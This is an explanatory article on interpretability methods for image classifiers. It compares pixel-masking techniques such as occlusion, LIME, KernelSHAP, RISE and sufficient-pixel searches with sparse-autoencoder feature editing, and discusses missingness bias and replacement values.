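# Pixel masking as a baseline for explaining image classifiers, compared with editing sparse features

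## Explaining a classifier by changing what it sees

To explain why an image classifier gives a photograph a certain label, pixel masking hides part of the photograph, runs the classifier again, and measures how far the score for that label falls. A newer approach leaves the photograph unchanged and edits sparse features, which are directions in the classifier's internal activations learned by a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. Neither method retrains the classifier. Masking is older and simpler, so it is the obvious baseline for feature editing. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what each method removes.

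### From pixels to scores

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixels and returns one number for every class on a fixed list. That number is the class score, or logit. It has no fixed scale and can be negative, so a score of 9 means little until one knows the scores of the other classes. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The classification margin compares the correct class with its closest rival. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a network to tell 70 families of aircraft apart and defines the margin as

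margin(x) = f_y(x) − max f_c(x), taken over all classes c other than y,

where f_y(x) is the score of the true class y for the image x. A negative margin means that the classifier got the picture wrong.

Which of these numbers is used can change what an experiment appears to find. In one of Sharma's tests, blurring a single patch in pictures of Boeing 737s, mostly around the rear landing gear, lowered the true class's score by 0.784 and its margin over the strongest rival by 1.395, so the strongest rival's score must have risen by about 0.6. The probability of the true class fell by only 0.002, which alone would have made the landing gear look unimportant. Softmax probabilities barely change when one class is far ahead. With two classes, for example, reducing the margin from 8 to 6.6 lowers the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.9986. Class scores can also mislead, because a disturbance that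 lowers every score by the same amount reduces the true class's score without changing the probabilities or the ranking.

An image classifier computes its scores from the pixels through a series of layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a convolutional network as one in which each layer slides a set of learned filters over the previous layer's output and sets negative responses to zero. Some layers then keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. One filter's responses across the image form a feature map. The first layer of their network turned a 224 × 224 pixel crop into 96 maps of 55 × 55 positions, and the top convolutional layer produced 256 maps of 6 × 6. The activation vector of a position is the list of numbers at that position, one from each map. Sharma's network, a modern convolutional design called ConvNeXt,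 ends with 7 × 7 positions, each with a vector of 768 numbers. It averages these 49 vectors and computes the class scores from the average.

Vision transformers compute activation vectors differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image of H × W pixels into squares of side P, which makes N = HW/P² patches, or 196 for a 224 × 224 image and 16-pixel squares. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in the model's "Base" size), and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. Another vector, the class token, starts with no image content, and the network computes the class scores from it after the last layer.

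In every layer of a transformer, self-attention lets each patch's vector use information from all the others. In a late layer, the vector for a patch showing a bird's wing may therefore also carry information about the branch behind it. Convolutional networks mix information more gradually, between neighbouring cells, but after many layers one cell of a 7 × 7 grid also depends on a wide area of the image. So hiding a patch of pixels is different from editing the activation vector at the same position.

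### Active is one thing, needed is another

Recording which parts of a network respond to a picture is easy, but the strongest response does not always show what the label depends on. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a car and found that the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, although the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork. In another photograph, the strongest map responded to human faces, while the score depended on a dog. These are two chosen examples, so they don't show how common the mismatch is.

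Observation shows only that an active feature and an output occur together. The output may not depend on the feature, because later layers may ignore it, something else may cancel it, or a second feature may carry the same information. To test whether it does, we have to change the feature, leave the rest alone as far as possible, and look at the output again. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that agree in everything except one circumstance.

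The vocabulary is not settled. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods into association, intervention and counterfactual. It reserves "intervention" for methods that manipulate a network's internals or its training, and classifies edits to the input image as "counterfactual". Both are interventions in the ordinary sense, because the experimenter makes the change.

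A dispute over class-selective units suggests that a single intervention may not settle which parts of a classifier matter. A unit is one neuron or one filter, and some units look important because they respond almost exclusively to one class. Morcos and colleagues silenced units and, as *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports, found that a unit's selectivity had little to do with how much accuracy the network lost. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objected that overall accuracy was the wrong measure, since highly selective units proved crucial for recognising specific classes. The objection has some merit, because a network trained on a thousand classes can lose one completely with little change in its average accuracy. But even when one counts only the worst-hit class, the correlation between selectivity and lost accuracy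 is weak, at about 0.22 in magnitude. Some selective units were critical for a class, but many had little effect.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) lists reliance on silencing one unit at a time among the limits of this work. If two units carry the same signal, silencing only one of them changes little. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by training networks under a penalty that discouraged selectivity. According to the summary in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), they found that selectivity is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for good performance. I would conclude only that a claim about dependence needs an intervention, and that an intervention that changes nothing doesn't prove the part irrelevant.

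An attribution gives each part of an image a score for its contribution to the class score, and is usually drawn as a heatmap. It is faithful to the degree that it matches what the classifier's output depends on. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) measure this by treating an explanation as a rule that predicts how the classifier will respond to given changes, and counting how often the prediction fails. In one example, an existing heatmap method marked a truck's rear bumper as evidence for "truck", which a person might find sensible. But when they perturbed a box around the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, although the heatmap implied it would fall.

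### Two places to intervene on a blue jay

*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes a bird classifier that adds a single linear layer to CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images paired with text. The linear layer turns the class token into 200 class scores, one per species. When the classifier processes a photograph of a blue jay, we can intervene in two places.

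Masking interferes at the entrance. It replaces the image x with

x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·r,

where the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel and r is the replacement value. Pixels with m = 1 stay as they are, and pixels with m = 0 give way to r. Fong and Vedaldi use an average colour or random noise for r, and also blur, which fits the same formula for an all-or-nothing mask if r is a blurred copy of the photograph. The effect on class c is the difference f_c(x) − f_c(x′).

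A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so replacing pixel i changes the score by exactly w_i(x_i − r_i), the pixel's weight times the difference between its old and new values. If the replacement value is black (zero), a pixel that was already black gets an attribution of zero, however large its weight. Even for a linear classifier, then, the attribution depends on the replacement value as well as on the image and the classifier.

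If m is 0 over the jay's wing and r is grey, the whole network runs again on a jay with a grey patch. The patch removes the blue, the black bars, the edges of the feathers and the outline of the wing all at once, so we can't tell from a fall in the "blue jay" score which of them mattered. The patch also adds a flat grey shape of a kind that photographs of birds rarely contain, and this shape can shift the prediction by itself, an effect called missingness bias.

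Feature editing interferes partway through. Write the classifier as two stages: the first, h, turns the image into activation vectors z_1 to z_N, and the second, g, turns those vectors into class scores, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). Masking computes g(h(x′)). Feature editing lets h run on the untouched photograph, changes the vector of patch i to

z′_i = z_i + δ_i,

and lets g run on from there. In feature ablation the change δ_i equals −a_i·d, where d is the direction of the sparse feature and a_i its strength on that patch. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a direction they had identified as "blue feathers", the prediction moved to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Every pixel of the jay stayed blue throughout.

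The edit can thus change a specific property, provided that the direction represents that property, whereas masking can only remove a region of the image. But the edit comes late in the network. Stevens and colleagues edited the output of layer 11 in a 12-layer transformer, after the class token had had eleven layers to collect information about the wing. Editing only the patch vectors does not remove that information from the token. Masking removes the pixels before the first layer, so later layers can only infer them from the rest of the image.

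### Masking as the baseline, and the need for a random control

The word "baseline" has two meanings in this literature. In many papers on attribution it is the replacement value, or more generally the empty input from which a method starts. Integrated Gradients, for instance, adds up gradients along a path from a "baseline input" to the real image. Elsewhere it is a simple method or an untouched system that serves for comparison, as when Dosovitskiy and colleagues call the convolutional networks they compete against their baselines. Sharma's paper contains both uses. Two names keep them apart: replacement value for whatever fills the hole, and baseline only for the method of comparison. ("Feature" needs similar care. For Covert and colleagues it is any input to a model, such as a patient's age, and has nothing to do with sparse features.)

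Masking suits the role of baseline because its plain form needs only an image and the classifier's scores, with no training or access to the network's internals. Some refinements do use gradients, such as the masks that Fong and Vedaldi optimise. Feature editing requires more preparation. Stevens and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on 100 million activation vectors to obtain a dictionary of 24,576 directions, and somebody then had to look through example images to work out what a direction might represent. A masked photograph doesn't need this interpretation, since anyone can see which part is missing. The principle behind masking is also widely used. Covert and colleagues count 26 explanation methods that work by simulating the removal of inputs, including the popular LIME and SHAP.

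A baseline sets the level that a more demanding method has to beat to justify the extra effort, but its answers aren't necessarily correct. If masking points to a jay's head and feature editing to the colour of its wing, either may be mistaken, or both may be right about different things.

Each method also needs a control that applies the same intervention to a randomly chosen region or feature, because almost any damage to an image changes the scores. Sharma blurred the 3 × 3 block of positions around the patch where a chosen sparse feature was most active, and the true class's score fell by 4.503 on average. Blurring a block around a random position in the same image lowered the score by 1.074, so roughly a quarter of the first drop could be expected from blurring almost anywhere.

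A control can also be too lenient. Sharma's blocks are cut off at the image border, so a block around a position chosen uniformly at random from the 7 × 7 grid covers 7.4 positions on average, compared with nine for a block in the interior. That difference in size is too small to explain a fourfold difference. The control for feature ablation has a bigger problem. Zeroing a randomly chosen sparse feature across the whole image changed the class score by 0.000 on average, but a random draw will usually remove almost nothing, because the dictionary has 8,192 features and most of them are at or near zero on any given patch. A stricter control would draw only from features that are active on the same image about as strongly as the one being tested.

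## How masking assigns importance to parts of an image

If hiding a blue jay's wing lowers the "blue jay" score, the score depended on the wing, given everything else in the photograph. The wing alone might still not have been enough for the label, and the drop might have been different if other parts of the photograph were also hidden. Masking can therefore measure three things. A region is necessary if hiding only that region sharply lowers the score. It is sufficient if the score stays high when we hide everything else. Its average contribution is how much the score rises when the region is made visible, averaged over many combinations of visible and hidden surroundings.

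Suppose that only two regions of an image, A and B, affect a classifier's score, which is 0 with both hidden and 1 with both visible. In the redundant case, as with two strawberries in one picture, either region alone gives a score of 1, so each is sufficient but not necessary. In the joint case, which might arise if a classifier needs two wheels to recognise a bicycle, the score is 1 only when both regions are visible, so each is necessary but not sufficient.

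Covert and colleagues describe a masking method by three choices: how it removes part of the input, which output it records, and how it turns the recorded outputs into attributions. They combined choices from existing methods to build more than 60 new methods. Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and RISE differ mostly in how they compute the attributions, and this difference alone can make their maps disagree about the same classifier.

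### Sliding a patch across the image

Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion method covers one patch of the image at a time with a grey square to test whether that patch is necessary for the classifier's output. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the square as moving by a fixed step, from left to right and top to bottom. A patch's attribution is the drop in the score for class c, f_c(x) − f_c(x′), where x is the original image and x′ is the image with only that patch covered.

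The number of runs depends on the size of the patch and the step. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, a 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time has 13 × 13 = 169 positions. If it moves one pixel at a time, it has 193 × 193 = 37,249.

For each mask position, Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability of the correct class and the classifier's top label. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the top label changed to "tennis ball" as long as the ball stayed visible.

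In the redundant case, occlusion gives both A and B an attribution of 0, because when the patch covers one region, the other keeps the score at 1. Someone who saw only the map would conclude that neither region matters. In the joint case, covering either region drops the score from 1 to 0, so each region gets 1 and the attributions add up to 2, twice the whole score.

### LIME: a linear model fitted to random masks

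LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the image into segments, which are connected patches of similar pixels, also known as superpixels. They grey out a random selection of segments, run the classifier, and repeat this with new selections. Each masked image z has a matching list z′ of ones and zeros, one per segment, where 1 means visible. LIME then fits a linear model g(z′) = w·z′ to the scores by minimising

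Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

D is the distance between the masked image and the original. Masked images with little hidden get a larger weight π, and σ sets how quickly the weight declines as D grows. The coefficient w_i is the attribution of segment i. To keep the result readable, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a limited number of segments, ten in their image example, and fit coefficients only for those.

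Each random mask requires one run of the classifier. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's default settings as 50 segments and 1,000 masks, out of 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible masks. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception network.

What LIME measures depends on σ. If the linear model in the two-region example includes a constant term (the printed formula has none) and all four possible masks have equal weight, each region gets a coefficient of 0.5 in both the redundant and the joint case. If σ is so small that the fully hidden image has almost no weight, the coefficients approach 0 and 0 in the redundant case and 1 and 1 in the joint case, which are the occlusion values. Reducing σ therefore moves LIME from measuring average contribution towards measuring necessity,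 but the finished heatmap doesn't show which σ was used.

A linear model also can't represent redundant or joint evidence. With equal weights, it misses each of the four scores by 0.25 in both cases. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist where the classifier is highly non-linear, and they suggest measuring the error on the sampled masks and presenting it with the explanation. I think explanations should at least include this error, since the heatmap doesn't show it. They illustrate another limit with a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Every segment has the tone, so the presence or absence of segments can't explain the label.

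### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The Shapley value defines average contribution exactly. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the members. For an image with d regions, start with everything hidden and reveal the regions one by one in random order. Region i contributes the rise in the score at the moment it appears, and its Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

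φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ).

The sum runs over every set S of other regions, |S| is the number of regions in S, and f(S) is the score when only S is visible.

Two regions can be added in only two orders. In the redundant case, A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages 0.5. In the joint case, A adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, which also averages 0.5. B gets the same values by symmetry. Shapley values always add up to the score of the full image minus the score of the fully hidden one, but they don't show whether regions duplicate the same evidence or are all needed. If an image has ten strawberries and any one of them is enough for the classifier, each gets 0.1. Each of ten regions also gets 0.1 if the classifier needs all ten.

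The interaction f(A, B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither) does distinguish the cases, since it is −1 in the redundant case and +1 in the joint case. For an image with 50 segments, an experimenter can compute it for every pair by hiding segments singly and in pairs. That takes 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 runs, not many more than LIME's default. If the image contained three strawberries, this method would still overlook them, because hiding any two leaves the third visible.

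Computing Shapley values exactly takes 2^d runs. With 50 segments, a machine that classifies a thousand images per second would need about 36,000 years. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, estimates the values from a sample of masks. It fits a linear model as LIME does, but gives a mask that leaves the set S visible the weight

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The fit must also match the scores of the full and the fully hidden image exactly. If it included every mask, its coefficients would equal the Shapley values.

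LIME gives more weight to images with little hidden, whereas KernelSHAP gives more weight to images with either very little or almost everything hidden. With 50 segments, KernelSHAP gives the masks that leave a single segment visible about 13 times the total weight of those that leave 25. Its estimate therefore depends heavily on images that consist almost entirely of the replacement value.

### RISE: averages over random masks

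Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do without segments and without a linear model. They define the importance of a pixel λ as the classifier's average score over the random masks that leave this pixel visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ] ≈ 1/(E[M]·N) · Σ f(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ).

M_i is one of N random masks, ⊙ multiplies every pixel by its mask value, and E[M] is the average share of the image that stays visible. The method adds up all the masks, each weighted by the score its masked image received, which requires running the network N times. In a photograph of several sheep, the network ResNet50 also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

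Masking each pixel independently would work badly, because an image of H × W pixels has 2^(H×W) possible masks and slight changes in pixel values can cause large swings in the classifier's score. Petsiuk and colleagues instead draw a small grid of cells, each visible with probability p, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, and shift it by a random number of pixels. A coarse grid needs fewer samples but blurs the importance map, because neighbouring pixels nearly always appear and disappear together.

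In the two-region example with p = 0.5, RISE gives A and B a value of 1 each in the redundant case and 0.5 each in the joint case. A third region C with no influence on the score would get the average score over all masks, which is 0.75 in the redundant case and 0.25 in the joint case. A and B therefore exceed C by 0.25 in both cases, so a heatmap whose colours run from its lowest to its highest value would look the same for both. Subtracting the average score of the images in which a pixel was hidden would reduce C's value to 0 and leave A and B with 0.5 each in both cases, the same values LIME gives with equal weights.

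### Searching for a single mask

An alternative to averaging over random masks is to search for one mask that settles the matter. Fong and Vedaldi did this in 2017. Leaving out some terms that keep the mask smooth, they minimised

λ · Σ (1 − m) + f_c(x′),

where x′ is the masked image, m is the mask value of each pixel, and λ is the price of hiding one pixel. The result is the smallest deletion that destroys the class score. They also described the reverse search, for the smallest region that preserves it. Both need gradients, which tell the search how to adjust each mask value.

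Running both searches would distinguish the redundant case from the joint case, which Shapley values cannot do. In the redundant case, the smallest successful deletion covers both A and B, while the smallest preserved region is either one of them. In the joint case, the smallest deletion covers only one, and the smallest preserved region contains both. Occlusion also gives different values in the two cases, but in the redundant case it assigns zero to both A and B, which makes them look irrelevant, whereas the deletion search finds both.

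Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, developed the preserving search into a method called SEAMS. It minimises

‖ g(x̃) − g(x) ‖² + 2α,

where g is whichever output one wants to preserve, such as the class probability, x̃ is the masked image, and α is a budget for the visible area. The first term is an average over random crops, rotations and colour changes of x̃. SEAMS learns a positive number u for every pixel and computes the mask as α · u / mean(u), cut off at 1. Because of the division by the mean, a higher value for one pixel lowers the mask everywhere else. The pixels thus compete for a limited budget, and most end up either fully visible or fully hidden. Hidden pixels give way to a mixture of a distorted copy and a blurred copy of the same image. "Sufficient" here means sufficient on top of that mixture, as Trędowicz and colleagues themselves point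 out.

The optimisation takes between 600 and 6,000 forward and backward passes per image, or about 5 to 49 seconds on one graphics card, and longer runs make the mask sparser. Which pixels are enough depends on which output the mask must preserve. On ten test images, a small vision transformer needed a budget of 1.7% to keep the correct class at an average probability of 0.93, but 8.6% to preserve the whole class token, from which the network computes its scores.

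When a picture contains several identical objects, such as a basket of strawberries, SEAMS keeps one or a few and hides the others. Trędowicz and colleagues are right that this correctly answers a question about sufficiency. But the mask doesn't show that any of the hidden strawberries might have served as well, so a reader could wrongly conclude that they are irrelevant.

SEAMS masks for the vision transformer and for a convolutional network of similar size overlapped little. On average, the area that both masks selected was only 13% of the area that at least one selected, compared with about 60% for repeated runs on the same network. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two networks rely on different evidence. This is plausible, but the repeated runs are a weaker control than they look. According to the appendix, the search always starts from the same uniform mask, so the runs seem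 to differ only in their random distortions and crops. In an image with several strawberries, the search may select the same one every time although another would do. The correlation between the two networks' masks (0.27) was no higher than that between masks for a trained network and a copy with random weights (0.28), although the two networks' masks overlapped more in area.

Searching for a mask separately for each image is slow. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, avoid this by training a mask generator together with the classifier, so that a new image needs only one pass through each. The classifier learns from both masked and unmasked images. The method can explain only a classifier trained this way, not an existing one. The designers also choose in advance how much of the image the mask should show, by setting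 a target distribution for the mask's values with a mean of 0.29.

### Minimal sufficient pixel sets

SEAMS looks for a small region by trading area against accuracy. A minimal sufficient pixel set meets a stricter condition, which *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) states formally. A set of pixels is a sufficient explanation if the classifier still gives the original label when every other pixel is masked, and no smaller subset of it has this property. A set is a necessary explanation if masking it changes the label, and masking any smaller subset of it does not. A complete explanation satisfies both conditions.

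In the redundant case, {A} and {B are each sufficient explanations, and {A, B} is the only necessary one. The joint case is the reverse, with {A, B} the only sufficient explanation and {A} and {B} each necessary. A complete explanation must be both sufficient and necessary, which makes it {A, B} in both cases, so it can't distinguish them as either condition alone would.

Kelly and Chockler prove that finding such sets exactly is intractable in general (the decision problem is co-NP-complete), so they approximate them with a tool called ReX. It divides the image into four parts, masks them in every combination and checks which combinations of visible parts keep the label. It then divides the successful parts further and repeats the procedure from new random divisions, 20 times by default. Pixels that often appear in successful combinations rank highest. Finally, ReX reveals pixels in order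 of rank until the label returns. This took about 6 seconds per image on a ResNet50. The resulting set may not be minimal, because a high-ranking pixel stays in it even if later ones make it unnecessary.

The sets were small. Averaged over three networks and three collections of images, ReX needed 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the image. When Kelly and Chockler ranked the pixels by LIME's attributions instead, they needed 14%. But the definition requires only that the label come out on top, whatever its probability. In one example, the sufficient pixels of a washbasin gave the correct label with a confidence of 0.04, against 0.60 for the whole photograph. Restoring the original confidence took 82% of the image. (If a classifier happens to assign the original label to a fully masked image, the definition even makes the empty set the explanation.)

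A sufficient set of pixels can also stop being sufficient when more of the image is revealed. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that a ResNet50 classified as a ladybug. When they revealed 10 or 20 more pixels from the photograph (the caption and the text disagree about the number), the label changed to "eft", a young newt, although the complete photograph was again classified as a ladybug. So a sufficient set is enough only against the masked background on which it was found. Under a stricter definition, it must be enough against a range of backgrounds, which would generally require more pixels.

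Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, apply these sets to brain scans and photographs of skin lesions. Masking is difficult to use on an image that a classifier labels healthy, because there is no tumour to hide. So they first compute sufficient or complete sets for images labelled diseased. For each image labelled healthy, they find the most similar diseased one and collect the pixel values in its set. They then gradually shift the pixels inside a small rectangle of the healthy image towards those values until the label changes. If it never changes, they try a larger rectangle.

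With complete sets, this flipped the labels of 85% of 560 brain scans while keeping each image within 0.25 of the original on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference. It flipped the labels of 67% of 277 skin images at a looser limit of 0.48. Two methods that generate new images with a separate network changed the originals more, but they flipped more labels on skin lesions when larger changes were allowed.

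The meaning of a flip is less clear, because the procedure removes duplicate values and sorts the rest, which discards the tumour's shape and texture. A flipped label therefore shows that certain brightness or colour values in that rectangle are enough for the classifier to label the scan "diseased". This could expose a classifier that relies on brightness alone. Kelly and colleagues present the method as an audit of the model and do not claim that the altered scans look like real disease. They have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

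### Patch size, segmentation and number of samples

Patch size determines which evidence occlusion can detect. In the redundant case, a patch large enough to cover both A and B gives each a score of 1, whereas a smaller patch gave 0. But the large patch also gives 1 to whatever lies between them. A patch much smaller than an object may leave so much of it visible that the score hardly changes. Similarly, Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a good classifier can usually fill in a tiny blurred region from its surroundings. No single patch size is right, and a region that appears important only with large patches may well be redundant rather than unimportant.

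LIME divides an image into segments before it assigns importance, and all pixels in a segment get the same value. If a segment contains half a bird and some of the branch behind it, the branch gets the same value as that half of the bird. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) notes that even the number of segments depends on the image and the segmentation algorithm. LIME uses Quick-Shift by default, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) found that other algorithms led to different explanations for the same classifier on malaria images. According to *LIMEcraft* (2021), noise in the image can also change the sizes of the segments and therefore the areas that LIME marks as relevant. LIMEcraft lets the user outline segments by hand, which helps when a doctor knows where a lesion ends but also builds the doctor's expectations into the explanation.

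The number of samples matters only for methods that draw masks at random. The error of a RISE value is roughly s/√(pN), where s is the spread of the scores among the masked images. With s = 0.2, p = 0.5 and 1,000 masks, the error is about 0.009. A region that raises the average score by 0.25 stands out, but one that raises it by 0.01 can't be distinguished from noise. Halving the error takes four times as many masks. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the number of segments matters too, since 1,000 masks provide 20 per coefficient with 50 segments but only two with 500. Repeating the calculation with new random masks shows how large this error is, but it can't show whether the segments were poorly chosen, because every repetition uses the same ones.

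## What replaces the masked pixels, and the bias it causes

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so nobody can take a blue jay's wing out of its input without putting something else there. This leads to the main objection to masking. A masked photograph is unlike the photographs in the classifier's training set. On such an image, the output can reflect the mask as well as the visible content. The change in the class score therefore mixes the loss of the hidden evidence with a reaction to whatever covers it:

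f_c(x) − f_c(x′) = [f_c(x) − v] + [v − f_c(x′)],

where x is the original image, x′ the masked one, and v the score that the classifier would give if the wing were missing and nothing had taken its place. If the score falls from 9 to 4 and v is 7, the wing accounts for 2 points of the drop and the mask for 3. The experimenter sees only the total of 5. A convolutional network offers no way to measure v, and most remedies for the problem amount to different proposals for estimating it.

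How unusual a masked image is depends on the dataset and the mask. Some brain scans already contain black areas, and ordinary pictures often show one object partly hidden behind another. The objection that masked images are unusual applies more strongly to LIME and KernelSHAP, which hide much of the image at once, than to occlusion, which hides a single patch.

Even if a masked image is unusual, the mask itself changes the ranking of segments in a heatmap only if its effect on the classifier's score differs between regions. If the mask lowered the score by the same amount c for every hidden segment, LIME's coefficients would all rise by c and the ranking would stay the same. But the effect can easily differ, since a black square disappears against a night sky and creates four sharp edges on snow. The size of the effect in practice has to be measured by experiment.

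### From flatworms to crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared two image classifiers of similar size, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer ViT-S. They used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels one after another, either in random order or guided by a saliency map, which roughly locates the main object. For the ResNet, they painted the removed patches black. For the transformer, they deleted the patches' vectors, called tokens, before the first self-attention layer. Self-attention accepts any number of tokens, so the network runs on the remaining ones, each of which keeps the code for its position.

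Hiding part of a flatworm photograph changed the ResNet's label to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were hidden. The transformer either kept "flatworm" or changed to "sea slug". Across many images, with half of the patches hidden at random, the ResNet's labels were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's labels stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. Even with only a quarter of the image hidden, the ResNet's new labels were only distantly related to the original ones, as measured in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning.

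The ResNet also changed its labels quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first. They take this as a sign of bias, since those patches should matter little. That argument is weak by itself, because classifiers often use the background and the saliency map shows only roughly which patches matter. The specific wrong labels are better evidence. Losing half of a flatworm may justify a less certain answer or the name of another soft-bodied animal, but the label "crossword puzzle" is better explained by the pattern of black squares than by the missing pixels.

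Several other convolutional networks drifted in the same way, including one trained to resist deliberately misleading images. The effect also appeared with patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide, though it was weaker for very large ones, and with irregular segments instead of squares. Jain and colleagues also removed the people from 21,634 photographs and compared the labels for the other objects before and after. Painting the people black changed the ResNet's labels for those objects more than deleting the tokens changed the transformer's.

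These comparisons change both the network and the method of removing patches, but an appendix separates the two. When Jain and colleagues also painted patches black for the transformer, it still drifted much less than the ResNet, and deleting tokens reduced the drift further. A good part of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself. This matters for the comparison with feature editing because Stevens and colleagues edited features in a transformer, while Sharma edited them in a convolutional network. Plain masking is probably a fairer baseline in the transformer, although Jain and colleagues tested neither of those classifiers.

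### One photograph, eight replacement colours

To test whether the bias affects the explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME on each photograph with eight replacement colours, including black, white and pure red. Each run used 1,000 random masks. For every pair of colours, they compared the lists of highest-ranked patches from the two runs, measuring overlap as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For the ResNet, the lists from two colours overlapped barely more than two random lists.

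Part of this disagreement would arise even if the classifier didn't react unusually to the mask. Even with a linear classifier, masking a blue wing with blue removes less than masking it with red. The experiment can't separate this effect from the bias. Either way, two people who explain the same ResNet, one with black masks and the other with white, will often point to different parts of the picture. The transformer's lists agreed perfectly when its tokens were deleted, but only because deletion leaves no colour to vary.

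Jain and colleagues then hid the patches that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the label changed. For the ResNet, they tried LIME's ranking for that network, its ranking for a ResNet trained from a different random start, its ranking for the transformer, and a random ranking. Hiding the top patches changed the label about equally often with all four rankings. For the transformer, LIME's ranking for that network changed the label clearly more often than the other rankings did.

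LIME may have ranked the image patches well for the ResNet, even though Jain and colleagues call its explanations "indistinguishable from random explanations". Hiding almost any patches pushes the ResNet towards "crossword puzzle", so their test may have been unable to detect a good ranking. They acknowledge that bias in the evaluation plays a larger role here than the importance of the hidden region. Masks found with Fong and Vedaldi's gradient search also did no better than random ones in this test, and the same doubt applies to that result.

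### Putting a number on missingness bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure missingness bias by comparing how often a classifier predicts each class on masked images and on clean ones. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of frequencies:

bias = Σ q_k · ln(q_k / p_k), summed over all classes k.

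Here p_k is the share of clean images to which the classifier gives the label k, and q_k is the corresponding share of masked images. Suppose a classifier labels half of the clean scans "healthy" and half "tumour", but labels 90% of the masked scans "healthy" and 10% "tumour". The bias is then

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Identical frequencies give 0. The order of the two distributions matters: with the clean and the masked frequencies exchanged, the same example gives 0.51.

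Jain and colleagues used entropy, which measures how evenly the labels spread over the classes. When the clean labels spread almost evenly, as in their collection, entropy and KL divergence carry nearly the same information, because the KL divergence from an even spread over K classes equals ln K minus the entropy.

The KL measure compares only overall class frequencies, so it can miss errors. If masking made the classifier label every cat a dog and every dog a cat, the frequencies in a balanced collection would stay the same and the bias would be 0. The measure can also count correct behaviour as bias. When a mask hides the tumour in a scan, "healthy" is a reasonable label. If the masks hid every tumour in the balanced example, a faultless classifier would label all scans "healthy" and get a bias of ln 2, or about 0.69. Zero bias is therefore not always the right goal, especially on medical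 images, where one class means that something is absent.

### Other fillings

The simplest remedy is to fill the masked area with something less conspicuous than black. The mean colour of the dataset avoids the strongest contrasts, but the ResNet's predictions drifted about as much with it as with black. They also drifted about as much with a random colour for each image or for each pixel. Mean colour still produces a flat shape with visible edges, and it removes little from objects of a similar colour, such as the flank of a grey elephant covered with grey. Random pixels remove more, but they add a fine texture that photographs don't contain.

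Any fixed filling can also leave information behind. A mask that follows a bird's outline hides the feathers but leaves a bird-shaped silhouette, from which a classifier may still recognise the bird.

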